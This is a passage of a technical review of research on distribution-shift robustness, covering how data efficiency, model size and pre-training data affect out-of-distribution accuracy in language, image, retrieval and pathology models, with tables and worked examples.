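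Larger BERT models needed fewer NLI examples, but at equal ID accuracy they were no more robust on average. This is harder to reconcile with the argument, because NLI has some of the best-documented spurious correlations, and a model that needs fewer examples should benefit a lot from less exposure to those correlations. Perhaps a larger model also needs fewer examples to learn a spurious pattern.

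The zero-shot models lay on or below the trend for prompt-based fine-tuning, including the version of GPT-3 tested, which is far larger than BERT. Liu and colleagues call this surprising. It counts against the simple argument that models needing fewer labelled examples are more robust, since zero-shot models use none and should therefore have done best. However, effective robustness is hard to interpret for zero-shot models.

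The paper presents its results as curves without quantifying the gains, so "little change" is a judgement from plots. Some details may be noise. For instance, BERT Large was no more robust than BERT Base until ID accuracy on IMDb reached about 92%. Liu and colleagues suspect that training was unstable below that level, where BERT Large was trained on fewer than 1,000 examples.

### From single sentences to full reviews

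Larger BERT models were more robust on sentiment analysis on average, but less robust when trained on SST-2 and tested on IMDb. Liu and colleagues describe the larger models' IMDb accuracy as "lower" in one sentence and "unchanged" in another, and both descriptions can be true depending on what one holds fixed.

Suppose a small model gets 85% on SST-2 and 82% on IMDb, and a larger one trained on the same examples gets 90% and 82%. To compare the models at equal ID accuracy, one has to train the larger model on fewer examples, so that it also gets 85% on SST-2. If its IMDb accuracy then falls below 82%, the larger model is more data-efficient but less robust.

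Liu and colleagues attribute the reversal to the length of the reviews. IMDb reviews average 241 words, and the longest has 2,526, according to *Non-local Recurrent Neural Memory for Supervised Sequence Modeling* (2019). A single sentence, as in SST-2, often makes one judgement, while a full review may praise the acting, complain about the plot and only then reach a verdict. A classifier trained on SST-2, whatever its size, has no labelled examples of how to weigh such remarks against each other. A larger model can therefore be better at judging sentences without being better at judging reviews.

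This is plausible, but Liu and colleagues did not test it. One test would be to cut the IMDb reviews to a sentence or two and see whether the reversal goes away. Besides length, the datasets also differ in who wrote them, since critics wrote the SST-2 sentences and ordinary viewers wrote the IMDb reviews.

There is other evidence that length matters. *Text Length Adaptation in Sentiment Classification* (2019) treats transfer between short and long reviews as a separate problem and proposes two models for it, one of which handles a long text as a collection of short ones. Someone who expected longer reviews could make this kind of task-specific choice. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) lists long inputs among the shifts that still challenge modern language models.

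BERT Base did beat the LSTM on this same pair of datasets in Hendrycks and colleagues' experiment, though probably mostly because its in-distribution accuracy was higher. The two results are compatible because adding pre-training is different from enlarging a model that is already pre-trained.

Some results differed from the averages, in both directions. Prompts improved average robustness on NLI, but when BERT was trained on MultiNLI and tested on SNLI, they improved data efficiency without changing robustness. For question answering, more pre-training data left average robustness unchanged but helped models trained on SQuAD answer the biomedical questions in BioASQ, so the average would have misled someone building a biomedical search tool.

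### Images with few labels

Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, asked a related question about images. Given only a few thousand labelled images, which pre-trained models and training methods are robust? They used three datasets:

- For ImageNet, models had 1, 5 or about 13 labelled images per class. The OOD data were five other collections, which include sketches, paintings and objects seen from unusual angles.
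- For iWildCam, they had between 1,370 and 25,931 of the 129,809 training images, and the OOD images came from new cameras.
- For Camelyon17, they had between 3,000 and 30,000 of the 302,436 training images, and the OOD images came from a new hospital.

The table gives ID accuracy followed by OOD accuracy, in per cent. CLIP was trained on about 400 million captioned images. MSN and DINO were trained on ImageNet images without the labels, and the two supervised models were trained on labelled images. ImageNet-21k is a larger version of ImageNet. For every model except zero-shot CLIP, the researchers froze the pre-trained model, trained a classifier on its outputs, and averaged the results over the three sample sizes.

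| Pre-trained model | ImageNet | iWildCam | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 67.9 / 57.4 | 9.7 / 16.8 | 50.5 / 51.6 |
| CLIP | 50.8 / 27.5 | 23.8 / 19.1 | 84.9 / 77.3 |
| Supervised on ImageNet-21k | – | 16.8 / 16.9 | 85.2 / 81.1 |
| Supervised on ImageNet | – | 22.3 / 18.6 | 83.4 / 83.2 |
| MSN | 61.4 / 22.8 | 24.8 / 19.7 | 86.4 / 78.8 |
| DINO | 56.7 / 22.0 | 27.4 / 19.8 | 86.9 / 84.3 |

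On ImageNet, zero-shot CLIP has by far the highest OOD accuracy, and training a classifier on a few labels cuts that accuracy by more than half. A likely reason is that the new classifier has to learn each class from a handful of pictures, while zero-shot CLIP can use what it has already learned about the class names. The "cat" argument is a less likely explanation, because ID accuracy also falls by 17 points, and spurious correlations in the ID data would not explain that.

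Camelyon17 has two equally common classes, so zero-shot CLIP's 51.6% is about what guessing would achieve. DINO, pre-trained on a much smaller dataset, reaches 84.3%, but its classifier was trained on thousands of labelled slide images, while zero-shot CLIP had none. With the same labels, CLIP reaches 77.3%, so pre-training accounts for only about 7 points of the 33-point gap.

The table also allows a rough check on the link between data efficiency and OOD accuracy. All models below the first row had the same labels, so those with higher ID accuracy made better use of them. On iWildCam, the five models rank in the same order by ID and OOD accuracy. On Camelyon17, the model supervised on ImageNet ranks last on ID data but second on OOD data, while MSN ranks second on ID data but fourth on OOD data. On ImageNet, MSN beats CLIP by 10.6 points on ID data but loses to it by 4.7 on OOD data.

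Larger networks did not always perform better. Singh and colleagues compared two sizes of MSN and DINO, with about 22 million and 86 million weights. The larger MSN had the best results on ImageNet, but the smaller MSN did better on new cameras in iWildCam, and the smaller DINO did best on Camelyon17.

#### The baseline on Camelyon17

To calculate effective robustness, Singh and colleagues fitted a baseline to models pre-trained on ImageNet. The fit was good for ImageNet (R² = 0.94) and iWildCam (0.96) but poor for Camelyon17 (0.50). With the reported Camelyon17 values, w = 0.325 and b = 0.665, the baseline predicts an OOD accuracy of 66% for a model that gets 50.5% on ID data. But a model with that ID accuracy is close to guessing at the familiar hospitals, and it will also be guessing at the new one. Zero-shot CLIP's effective robustness of −14.6 points on Camelyon17 is therefore due more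 to the poor baseline than to a lack of robustness in CLIP.

On iWildCam, zero-shot CLIP has the opposite problem. Its effective robustness is 8.5 points because the baseline predicts near-zero OOD accuracy for a model with 9.7% ID accuracy, but its OOD accuracy is 23 points below that of an MSN model trained on the full dataset. Singh and colleagues count a method as an improvement only if effective and relative robustness are both positive, and they prioritize relative robustness on Camelyon17.

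#### One method that worked on all three datasets

Singh and colleagues also tested several methods meant to make fine-tuned models robust. Only WiSE-FT with CLIP, which averages the weights of zero-shot CLIP and a fine-tuned copy, improved robustness on all three datasets with every amount of training data. With few labels, its OOD accuracy was higher than DINO's by 33 to 41 points on ImageNet, 10 to 12 on iWildCam and 2 to 5 on Camelyon17.

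WiSE-FT is less universal than this suggests, because it was not quite the same method each time. The user has to choose α, the fine-tuned model's share of the average. Singh and colleagues normally used 0.5. On Camelyon17 they tried 0, 0.5 and 1, and ID accuracy was highest with α = 1, which means no averaging. With few labels, the even mixture got only 60.0% on OOD data, compared with 87.7% for the fine-tuned model alone. So the method that worked on Camelyon17 was plain fine-tuning of CLIP. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) also reports that the best α varied by dataset, at 0.8 for iWildCam and 0.9 for a set of satellite images, and describes WiSE-FT's OOD gains on them as limited.

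Singh and colleagues chose α with ID data alone, which a developer could do on any task without knowing anything about the shift. A defender of general-purpose methods could therefore reply that the procedure is general even if its outcome differs between datasets.

The other methods were less consistent. LP-FT trains a new final layer first and then the whole network. With CLIP, it raised OOD accuracy by 11.3 points over MSN on the full Camelyon17 dataset, but lowered accuracy by 3.2 points with 15,000 images. On iWildCam, LP-FT instead lost 6.1 points with the full dataset and gained 3.8 with about 13,000 images. Each experiment was run only twice, and the results could differ a lot between runs. For LP-FT with 3,000 Camelyon17 images, the standard deviation was 6.6 points.

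### Whether "no universal gains" follows

Liu and colleagues conclude that general-purpose methods are "unlikely to yield universal OOD robustness improvements". If "universal" means "on every shift", one solid counterexample is enough to support this conclusion, and the reversal on IMDb and CLIP's failure on Camelyon17 are both good candidates.

But a developer who doesn't know which shift is coming would want to know whether larger models and more pre-training usually help, even if they sometimes fail. Liu and colleagues' results are fairly encouraging about that. No method lowered average robustness on any task, and methods that left it unchanged still saved labels. Their other conclusion, that task-specific decisions may often be necessary, depends on how often general methods fail to improve robustness, and three tasks are too few to tell.

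The models are also small and old. BERT Large has about 340 million weights, and a billion tokens is very little pre-training text by current standards. The study left out in-context learning and PEFT, which Liu and colleagues suggest for future work, and included no tasks in which a model writes free text. Later studies fill some of these gaps, but they tend to change the question as well as the models, so they are not strict replications.

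#### Newer language models

In the closest follow-up, *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models from the OPT and OLMo2 families, with up to 32 billion weights, on 32 to 128 examples from SNLI or MultiNLI. They combined prompts with LoRA, a form of PEFT, and tested the models on seven other NLI datasets.

They wanted to know whether a model that is robust on one test set is also robust on another. At regular points during training, they measured accuracy on every dataset and fitted a curve f that predicts OOD accuracy from ID accuracy. The remainder is

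e = OOD accuracy − f(ID accuracy)

which is much like effective robustness, except that the baseline comes from the model's own training run. They then calculated the correlation between the remainders for each pair of test sets. If robustness were one general property, these correlations should be mostly positive. In fact their signs varied from pair to pair, and the same pair could have a positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another. The correlations did not get stronger in larger models.

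The accuracies show the same thing. After training on SNLI, the largest OPT model got 86.0% on MultiNLI but 49.7% on PAWS, where guessing gives 50%. The largest OLMo2 model got 69.6% on PAWS but only 60.7% on SciTail, where OPT got 76.8%. Boglioni and colleagues studied only NLI and did not compare models by data efficiency, so their results support the narrower point that robustness on one test set is weak evidence of robustness on another.

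Their figures also show accuracy rising with model size. The OPT model with 30 billion weights scored 96.1% on SNLI and 86.0% on MultiNLI, compared with 94.2% and 78.6% for the model with 2.7 billion. Most of the gain on MultiNLI may come from better ID accuracy rather than greater robustness, as with BERT. If the baseline has a slope of 1 on the logit scale, the improvement on SNLI alone predicts about 85% on MultiNLI.

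*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) is more favorable to large models. It describes language models fine-tuned to predict the choices people make in psychology experiments. After fine-tuning, larger models led by only 0.014 and 0.026 on the paper's scale for experiments from the training collection, but by 0.104 and 0.172 for experiments from outside it. This is close to a comparison at equal ID accuracy, and size clearly helped.

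For models that take images and text, *OODBench* (2026) found no such pattern. The 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL beat the 7-billion-parameter version on difficult OOD images from three of four sources (80.6% to 77.7%, 64.0% to 57.6% and 81.2% to 75.4%). The larger version was slightly better on the fourth.

*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the two methods on artificial languages whose strings follow fixed rules. Fine-tuning did better on new strings from the training language, but the two methods did almost equally well on other languages. As with the larger BERT models on IMDb, an advantage on ID data did not carry over to OOD data.

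The choice of labelled examples also matters. *Contrast Matters* (2026) studies models fine-tuned to use labelled examples in their input. Models trained with random examples later made little use of closely related ones. Those trained with very similar examples did worse when no close match was available and were more likely to copy a label. Mixing similar and dissimilar examples fixed both problems across translation, database queries and semantic parsing. Robustness therefore depended on a design decision, but the same decision worked for several tasks.

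#### Newer image models

Zero-shot results on Camelyon17 have stayed poor. *Learning to Adapt Frozen CLIP for Few-Shot Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports 50.1% for the CLIP architecture that Singh and colleagues used, while methods that adapt CLIP to the new hospital reach 93% or more. Jeon, Choi and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a general model that OpenAI released in 2024, in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025). GPT-4o got about 58% on Camelyon17, but 93% when identifying shapes in simple artificial images under shifts in colour and size. More recent models may do better.

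The same study contains some of the best evidence for general-purpose methods. Jeon, Choi and colleagues compared 26 methods on 168 pairs of training and test data, and found that methods helping with one kind of shift tended to help with others. Pre-training on ImageNet raised the average accuracy of four standard network architectures from 51.0% to 67.0% on real-world datasets. These gains are in OOD accuracy, so they may partly reflect better ID accuracy.

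Pre-training on medical images helps models handle the shift between hospitals but has not made them fully robust to it. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten models pre-trained on tissue slides and found that all of them strongly represented which hospital a slide came from. When a classifier built on one of these models confused two types of cancer, it tended to be misled by other slides from the same hospital. A later comparison of 20 such models, described in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), found a correlation of 0.69 between the amount of training data and robustness, but none of the models was fully robust.

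Results from wildlife cameras are similar, and they come from a larger study than Singh and colleagues'. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (Jeon, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested BioCLIP 2, a model pre-trained on images of living things, zero-shot on 546 cameras, with a list of the species expected at each one. Accuracy was above 90% at 161 cameras and between 50% and 80% at 162.

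Fine-tuning a model on a camera's earlier photographs often made it less accurate on later ones, because the animals and the background changed over time and some species had very few examples. Across twenty cameras, average accuracy fell from 75.8% zero-shot to 53.2% after ordinary fine-tuning. Jeon, Tian and colleagues raised it to 82.2% by combining parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) with a training objective that gives rare species more weight. They say that predicting whether the zero-shot model will be good enough at a location before installing a camera there is an open problem.

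## Larger models

In Liu, Kumar and colleagues' experiments, larger BERT models needed fewer labels on all three tasks, but at equal in-distribution accuracy they were clearly more robust on only one. Hendrycks and colleagues had also reported in 2020 that larger language models were not necessarily more robust than smaller ones. Researchers have since tested a much wider range of model sizes in search engines, image classifiers, pathology models and chatbots. Their results still differ, partly because they define robustness differently.

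### Why size might help or hurt

A larger model can represent more features of its input. A small image model might tell waterbirds from landbirds mainly by colour and background, while a larger one could also detect the shape of the feet, which still helps when the background changes. Larger language models also tend to be better at in-context learning, so they can do a task without fine-tuning on narrow data.

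Larger models may also be more robust because fine-tuning leaves more of their pre-trained features intact. In very wide networks, each weight has to move less to fit the same data. This explanation of robustness is still a conjecture.

The main reason to expect harm is that a larger model can memorise more. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) explains that an ordinary classifier first finds a spurious feature that lets it label most training examples correctly and confidently. Those examples then produce almost no error, so the model learns little more from them about the features that determine the label. The remaining error comes from the exceptions, such as waterbirds on land, and the model overfits to them.

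Simplified data show why capacity matters here. Li and colleagues simulate examples with one reliable feature, one spurious feature that matches the label 90% of the time, and 1,024 features of pure noise. Logistic regression without regularisation ends up with the smallest weights that put every training example on the correct side by a fixed margin. To raise one example's score by 1 through its noise alone, the classifier needs weights with a squared length of about

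1 / (number of noise features × their variance)

With 1,024 noise features and a variance of 0.36, this is about 0.003. With 100 noise features it would be 0.028, roughly ten times as much. More features therefore make it easier to memorise an exception and keep relying on the spurious feature. In the simulation, logistic regression gave the spurious feature substantial weight until it had thousands of training examples. However, noise features are only a rough stand-in for the extra weights of a neural network.

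Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues found that making a classifier larger could lower its out-of-distribution performance (*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, 2020). A model is overparameterised when it has more weights than it needs to fit its training data.

### Search models that improve with size

Some of the clearest positive evidence comes from dense retrieval, in which a model turns a query and each passage into vectors and ranks the passages by how well the vectors match. Liu, de Rijke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval*, fine-tuned BERT models with 0.5 to 87 million weights, not counting word embeddings, on English web searches. They then tested the models on BEIR, a collection of 18 retrieval datasets from other sources, and ran a parallel experiment in Chinese. OOD loss fell smoothly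 with size, following

loss = (M / number of weights)^μ + δ

Here M and μ are fitted constants, and δ is the part of the loss that no increase in size would remove. The fit was close, with an R² of 0.989 for OOD data in the Chinese experiment.

ID performance improved faster with model size than robustness did. In a second fit, which also accounts for the amount of training data, μ was 0.38 for ID data and 0.10 for robustness. For this fit, Liu, de Rijke and colleagues defined robustness as an average over OOD data and deliberately manipulated passages. With unlimited training data, a model ten times larger would cut the removable part of the loss by 58% on ID data but by only 21% on the robustness measure.

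These are raw OOD results, so the gain may come entirely from better ID performance, though it is useful to someone building a search engine either way. The projections are also uncertain. Liu, de Rijke and colleagues estimate that improving a 7-billion-parameter model by 10% on both measures would take about 175 billion parameters and ten times the training data, but a model that size would be about 2,000 times the size of the largest model in their fit.

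*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) shows that a larger model can be more robust without having higher ID accuracy. There are often several ways to split a word into tokens, and the researchers tested Qwen3 models on maths problems in several languages, using ordinary text with unusual splits. From the 4-billion to the 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy with normal splits stayed at 44–45%, while the drop under unusual splits shrank from 21.09% to 16.21%. This change to the input is artificial, and users would rarely cause it.

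Larger models also seem to resist adversarial attacks better. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 vision models and found that a tenfold increase in model size reduced the success rate of attacks by 13.4% on average, while a tenfold increase in training data reduced it by 3.2%. However, resistance to attacks may not carry over to images from a new hospital or camera.

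### A capacity bound for in-context learning

*Bigger Is Safer* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) gives a theoretical argument for larger models. It studies a very simple transformer, with one layer of linear attention, that learns from worked examples in its prompt. Each task is a linear regression with d input features, and the prompt contains N examples. After ideal pre-training, the model predicts as ridge regression would, fitting the examples while keeping the regression weights small.

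An adversary may then shift the distribution of tasks by up to a distance ρ. The distance is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one has to move probability to turn one distribution into another. The bound is

worst-case error ≤ ordinary error + C₁ρ√(d/m) + C₂ρ²/√N + terms of order 1/N

where m is the dimension of each attention head and measures the model's capacity. The first term with ρ covers a shift in the average task, and the second covers a change in how much tasks vary.

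Suppose a user can accept an extra error of ε, and the terms containing N are small. The tolerable shift is then at least

ρ = (ε / C₁)√(m / d)

so quadrupling m doubles it. If N stays fixed while m grows, the ρ² term eventually dominates, and the bound no longer guarantees square-root growth. A larger model would then need more worked examples to benefit fully from its size.

The key steps of the derivation have a computer-checked proof, but the result depends heavily on Zhang, Zhang and Liu's assumption that the model's sensitivity to a change of task falls in proportion to √(d/m). Ridge regression itself does not involve m, so the capacity term comes from this assumption. The theorem therefore shows how much robustness follows if larger models are less sensitive, but does not explain why they would be.

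In simulations with m between 4 and 1,024, the tolerable shift grew roughly as m to the power 0.453, close to the predicted 0.5. The researchers also tested 21 language models with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters by reversing the labels of some worked examples in the prompt. They recorded the largest share of reversed labels at which a model still got more than 70% of its answers right. With eight examples, this share rose with model size across three Qwen2.5 models, from 0.44 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.51 at 1.5 billion and 0.59 at 3 billion.

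The results move in the predicted direction but do not fit the formula well. The second model's attention heads are twice as large as the first's, which should have raised the share from 0.44 to about 0.62. The third model's heads are the same size as the second's, so the formula predicts no further gain. With four examples, the 3-billion-parameter model did slightly better than the 7-billion-parameter one (0.60 versus 0.57). Zhang, Zhang and Liu suggest that depth adds capacity, since the 3-billion-parameter model has more layers. But in another model family, a 24-layer model tolerated fewer reversed labels than a 12-layer one.

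The 70% threshold also mixes robustness with ordinary accuracy. A model that gets 95% right with correct labels can lose 25 points before it fails the test, while one that starts at 72% can lose only two. The 0.90 correlation between accuracy with correct labels and the tolerable share is therefore unsurprising. Tolerable shares above one half are even harder to interpret. If most of the labels in the prompt are wrong, a model that learned from them would reverse its answers. One that still gets 70% right is probably ignoring the labels and using what it already knew about the task, which could be useful but isn't robust in-context learning. The researchers call the experiment a qualitative stress test because reversed labels do not match the shift in their theorem.

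### Image classifiers trained from scratch

Li and colleagues tested model size on three of the standard shifts: Waterbirds, Camelyon17 and FMoW, a set of satellite images from different regions and years. They trained ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152, three depths of a common image network, without pre-training. For each network, they tried several learning rates and strengths of regularisation and chose the settings by ID accuracy. Larger networks did no better on Waterbirds or Camelyon17. On FMoW, ResNet-101 did better than ResNet-50, but ResNet-152 did not improve on ResNet-101.

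The models cover a narrow range of sizes, from about 26 million to about 60 million weights. The extra layers did little for either ID or OOD accuracy, so the result doesn't show that size makes classifiers less robust. It suggests that these networks were already large enough for what they could learn from the data.

The training objective may explain part of this. Li and colleagues also trained generative classifiers, which learn what the inputs in each class look like and choose the class that makes a new input most probable. Such a model cannot meet its objective by relying on a single feature, because it has to model the whole image or text. Larger generative classifiers did better on both ID and OOD data in FMoW and CivilComments. On Camelyon17, however, a model 5.5 times larger had clearly lower OOD accuracy, which the researchers attribute to overfitting.

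### Image-text models

Pre-training on billions of images gives a large model much more to learn. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 such models zero-shot, with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. It measured overall accuracy on ImageNet and worst-group accuracy on two datasets with known misleading clues. In CelebA, the model must classify a person's hair as blond or not, and gender is the misleading clue. In UrbanCars, it must tell city cars from country cars in composite pictures, where the background and a second object, such as a cow or a traffic light, may both be misleading.

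Across all 194 models, size had a rank correlation of 0.68 with ImageNet accuracy, 0.48 with worst-group accuracy on CelebA and 0.05 on UrbanCars. Larger models also tend to have different training data, so Sarridis and colleagues picked out eleven groups of models that differ only in size. The table shows the change in percentage points from the smallest to the largest model in each group. The number after each training dataset is the image resolution in pixels.

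| Model family and training data | ImageNet | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, LAION-2B, 224 | +4.9 | +4.3 | +5.6 |
| CLIP, CommonCrawl, 224 | +3.0 | −5.5 | +7.6 |
| CLIP, MetaCLIP2, 224 | +6.8 | +3.1 | +5.9 |
| CLIP, MetaCLIP2, 378 | +0.7 | +1.6 | −45.6 |
| CLIPA, DataComp, 224 | +3.1 | −1.5 | +5.6 |
| CLIPA, DataComp, 336 | +2.6 | −2.1 | 0.0 |
| SigLIP, WebLI, 256 | +4.6 | −0.7 | −24.8 |
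| SigLIP, WebLI, 384 | +3.6 | −3.1 | −10.4 |
| SigLIP2, WebLI, 256 | +5.2 | −0.8 | −32.0 |
| SigLIP2, WebLI, 384 | +4.3 | −0.9 | −4.8 |
| SigLIP2, WebLI, 512 | +2.2 | −1.1 | −25.6 |

ImageNet accuracy rose with model size in every group, so a developer who looked only at ImageNet would always choose the larger model. On UrbanCars, all five SigLIP groups got worse, while four of the six CLIP and CLIPA groups got better. The effect of size seems to depend on the model family or its training data, but the two can't be separated using these groups.

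Sarridis and colleagues summarise the matched groups as average changes of +2.63 points on ImageNet, −0.56 on CelebA and −4.22 on UrbanCars. The 26 comparisons behind these averages are all the possible pairs within eleven groups, so many of them share a model. On UrbanCars, 12 were positive and 13 negative, so a few very large drops account for much of the average, and the effect of size looks unreliable rather than consistently harmful. The correlation between size and UrbanCars accuracy also depends on the wording of the prompts, and rose from 0.05 to 0.19 with a different set.

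### Answers written on the image

In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) changed images in ways that should not affect the correct answer and counted how often a model's answer changed. In one test they wrote a phrase such as "Answer is B" on the image, always naming an option the model had not chosen. On MMMU, a set of questions from many academic subjects, the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model changed 25.4% of its answers. The rate was 48.8% at 4 billion parameters, 38.5% at 8 billion and 39.3% at 32 billion. All the larger models were less stable than the smallest, but the rate did not rise steadily with size. The researchers don't rely on the 32-billion-parameter result, because that model's accuracy on unchanged images was unexpectedly low under their scoring method.

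The rate also rose with model size in two other families. It rose from 20.2% for Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters to 31.8% with 12 billion, and from 8.6% for LLaVA-OneVision with 0.5 billion parameters to 12.6% with 7 billion.

The written text works partly as an instruction. On SEED-Bench, another set of questions about images, the smallest Qwen model changed its answer 19.2% of the time when the text named an option, compared with 6.4% for random letters and 4.3% for an empty box. Larger models might change their answers more often because they are better at reading and following text, which would be a different weakness from relying on a spurious correlation. A changed answer can also be an improvement. When the text was added, 881 of the smallest Qwen model's answers changed from wrong to right and 685 changed from right to wrong.

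Following instructions cannot explain all the results, though. On SEED-Bench, the larger Gemma model also changed its answers more often than the smaller one when the researchers rotated the image (25.9% versus 17.3%) or moved it sideways by a few pixels (14.5% versus 9.7%), even though it was more accurate on unchanged images.

### Pathology models

A hospital choosing a model for tissue slides has to decide whether a very large one is worth the cost. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) compared two older ResNets with twelve models pre-trained on tissue images, the largest of which had more than a billion parameters. They froze each model, trained a simple classifier on its outputs, and tested it on four datasets.

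To create a shift, they grouped similar images into five clusters, trained the classifier on four and tested it on the fifth. They compared its AUC with the AUC from ordinary random splits. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Large and mid-sized pathology models such as Virchow2, UNI2 and H-Optimus lost about 0.07 AUC on average. Earlier or smaller pathology models and the ResNets lost up to 0.36.

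Performance on the unfamiliar clusters rose a little with model size up to about 600 million parameters, then levelled off or declined slightly. Over all models and datasets, its correlation with size was only 0.22 (p = 0.096). The researchers also applied eleven kinds of image change, such as blur, noise and different staining. Robustness to these changes levelled off beyond 300 to 600 million parameters, and its correlation with size ranged from 0.15 to 0.55 depending on the dataset.

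Pathology pre-training therefore seems worthwhile, while the largest models offer little advantage over mid-sized ones. The study cannot show that size itself stops helping, because the models also differ in architecture, training method and data. A billion-parameter model with better data might still beat the mid-sized ones.

### The largest language models

In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied Tülu 3, an open family of assistants with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. All three models were fine-tuned on the same data, which makes this a fairly clean comparison. The data contained accidental patterns. For example, answers to prompts with the phrase "Write a Python function" went straight to the code, and answers to questions in Malay or Indonesian were very short.

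The researchers added each such feature to new prompts and measured how much it changed the models' behaviour. The smallest model learned the spurious patterns most consistently, but there was no clear trend with size, and a 50-fold increase in parameters did not stop the models from learning them. The three patterns in this comparison mostly affect the style of an answer, so the result is weaker evidence about how often size prevents wrong answers.

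Murray and colleagues also built a tool that searches for prompts on which a model behaves inappropriately, and used it on leading commercial models from late 2025, since replaced by newer ones. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. Unjustified contradictions like this occurred on 52% of the prompts that the search produced for Haiku, 39% for the larger Sonnet and 9% for Opus, the largest of the three. The rates of unnecessary use of computer code were 28%, 15% and 32%, so they did not fall steadily with size. Because the tool searches for failures, these rates do not show how often users would encounter them. The three models may also differ in training, not only in size.

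### Where size seems to help

The best clue comes from UrbanCars, because Sarridis and colleagues also measured accuracy separately for each kind of picture. The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 when the background and the second object both matched the car, 0.49 when only the background was misleading, 0.25 when only the second object was, and 0.16 when both were. The models and the task were the same in each case, so this comparison is more informative than one between studies. Larger models seem to get better at using the whole scene, which helps much less when the scene is misleading.

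This could also explain the smooth gains in dense retrieval. Signs that a passage answers a query, such as shared names and topics, probably remain useful in most collections, so a model that uses them better will improve on both ID and OOD data. This is a conjecture, because Liu, de Rijke and colleagues did not test datasets where such signs are misleading.

Increasing model size may also help only when training gives the extra capacity something useful to learn. Once a classifier fits a few thousand bird photographs, further training does little to improve its features, however large it is. Pre-training and generative objectives both require a model to learn more, and with either, increasing its size sometimes helps. But the SigLIP models were trained on ten billion image-text pairs and still got worse on UrbanCars as their size increased, so plentiful training data is not enough.

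A good test of these ideas would compare models of different sizes from one family, with the same pre-training data and equal ID accuracy. It would include shifts where a known clue stays useful and others where it reverses. The Tülu 3 models cover a suitable range of sizes and share their fine-tuning data, but Murray and colleagues measured learned habits instead of accuracy under a shift.

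## More and broader pre-training data

CLIP raised hopes that sufficiently broad pre-training data could make image models robust in general. It could classify ImageNet photographs zero-shot, by comparing each one with the class names. Standard ImageNet models lose much of their accuracy on sketches, artworks and unusual photographs of the same objects. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reported that the zero-shot model shrank that loss by up to 75%. But training a classifier on CLIP's outputs with ImageNet labels removed most of this advantage. Accuracy rose by 9.2 points on ImageNet but fell slightly on average under distribution shift.

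Developers often fine-tune anyway, because zero-shot models are usually less accurate on ID data. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, studied how much pre-training contributes to robustness after fine-tuning. They fitted a baseline to 78 ImageNet models trained from scratch and compared it with 55 models that were pre-trained and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. Some of the pre-trained models had substantial effective robustness on ImageNet Sketch, a collection of drawings, but none had more than 1.80 points on ImageNetV2, even though the largest had a billion weights and had been pre-trained on two billion captioned images.

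Their explanation is a rule of thumb: pre-training can help a model extrapolate, but it does not correct biases in the fine-tuning data.

### Why the starting point matters only in some directions

Logistic regression shows where such a rule could come from. The model gives each feature of an input x a weight, adds up the weighted features to get a score w·x, and predicts the label +1 with probability σ(w·x). Training minimises

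loss = Σ ln(1 + e^(−y w·x))

where the label y is +1 or −1. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps of size η:

w ← w + η Σ y σ(−y w·x) x

Each step therefore adds a combination of the training inputs to the weights. If a feature is zero in every training input, its weight never changes. Pre-training affects the result only through the initial weights.

Suppose a classifier has to tell cats (+1) from dogs (−1), and all its training photographs show animals by day. The feature x₁ is +1 indoors and −1 outdoors. In 75% of the photographs the setting matches the animal, with cats indoors and dogs outdoors. The feature x₂ describes the animal's outline in the dark. It is +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog at night, and 0 in every daytime photograph. Averaged over the training set, a step is

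w₁ ← w₁ + η(0.75 − σ(w₁))
w₂ ← w₂ + 0

The first weight stops changing when σ(w₁) = 0.75, which means w₁ = ln 3, or about 1.10. It reaches this value whether it starts at 0 or at 3. A model trained from scratch might start at (0, 0) and end at (1.10, 0). A model that has already learned what cats look like at night might start at (0, 2) and would end at (1.10, 2).

For a cat at night, in a setting too dark to make out, x = (0, 1). The model trained from scratch gives "cat" a probability of 50%, and the pre-trained model gives it σ(2), or 88%. For a cat outdoors by day, x = (−1, 0), and both models give "cat" only 25%. The pre-trained model started with no bias toward either setting, but fine-tuning gave it the same bias as the model trained from scratch.

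Cohen-Wang and colleagues prove the general version. If W is the space that the training inputs span, then with a suitable learning rate

final weights = w* + the part of the initial weights perpendicular to W

where w* lies in W and depends only on the training data. The proof assumes that the loss has a minimum, which rules out data that some choice of weights classifies perfectly. Large neural networks often do classify all their training data correctly, and fine-tuning also changes their features, so for them the theorem is only a guide.

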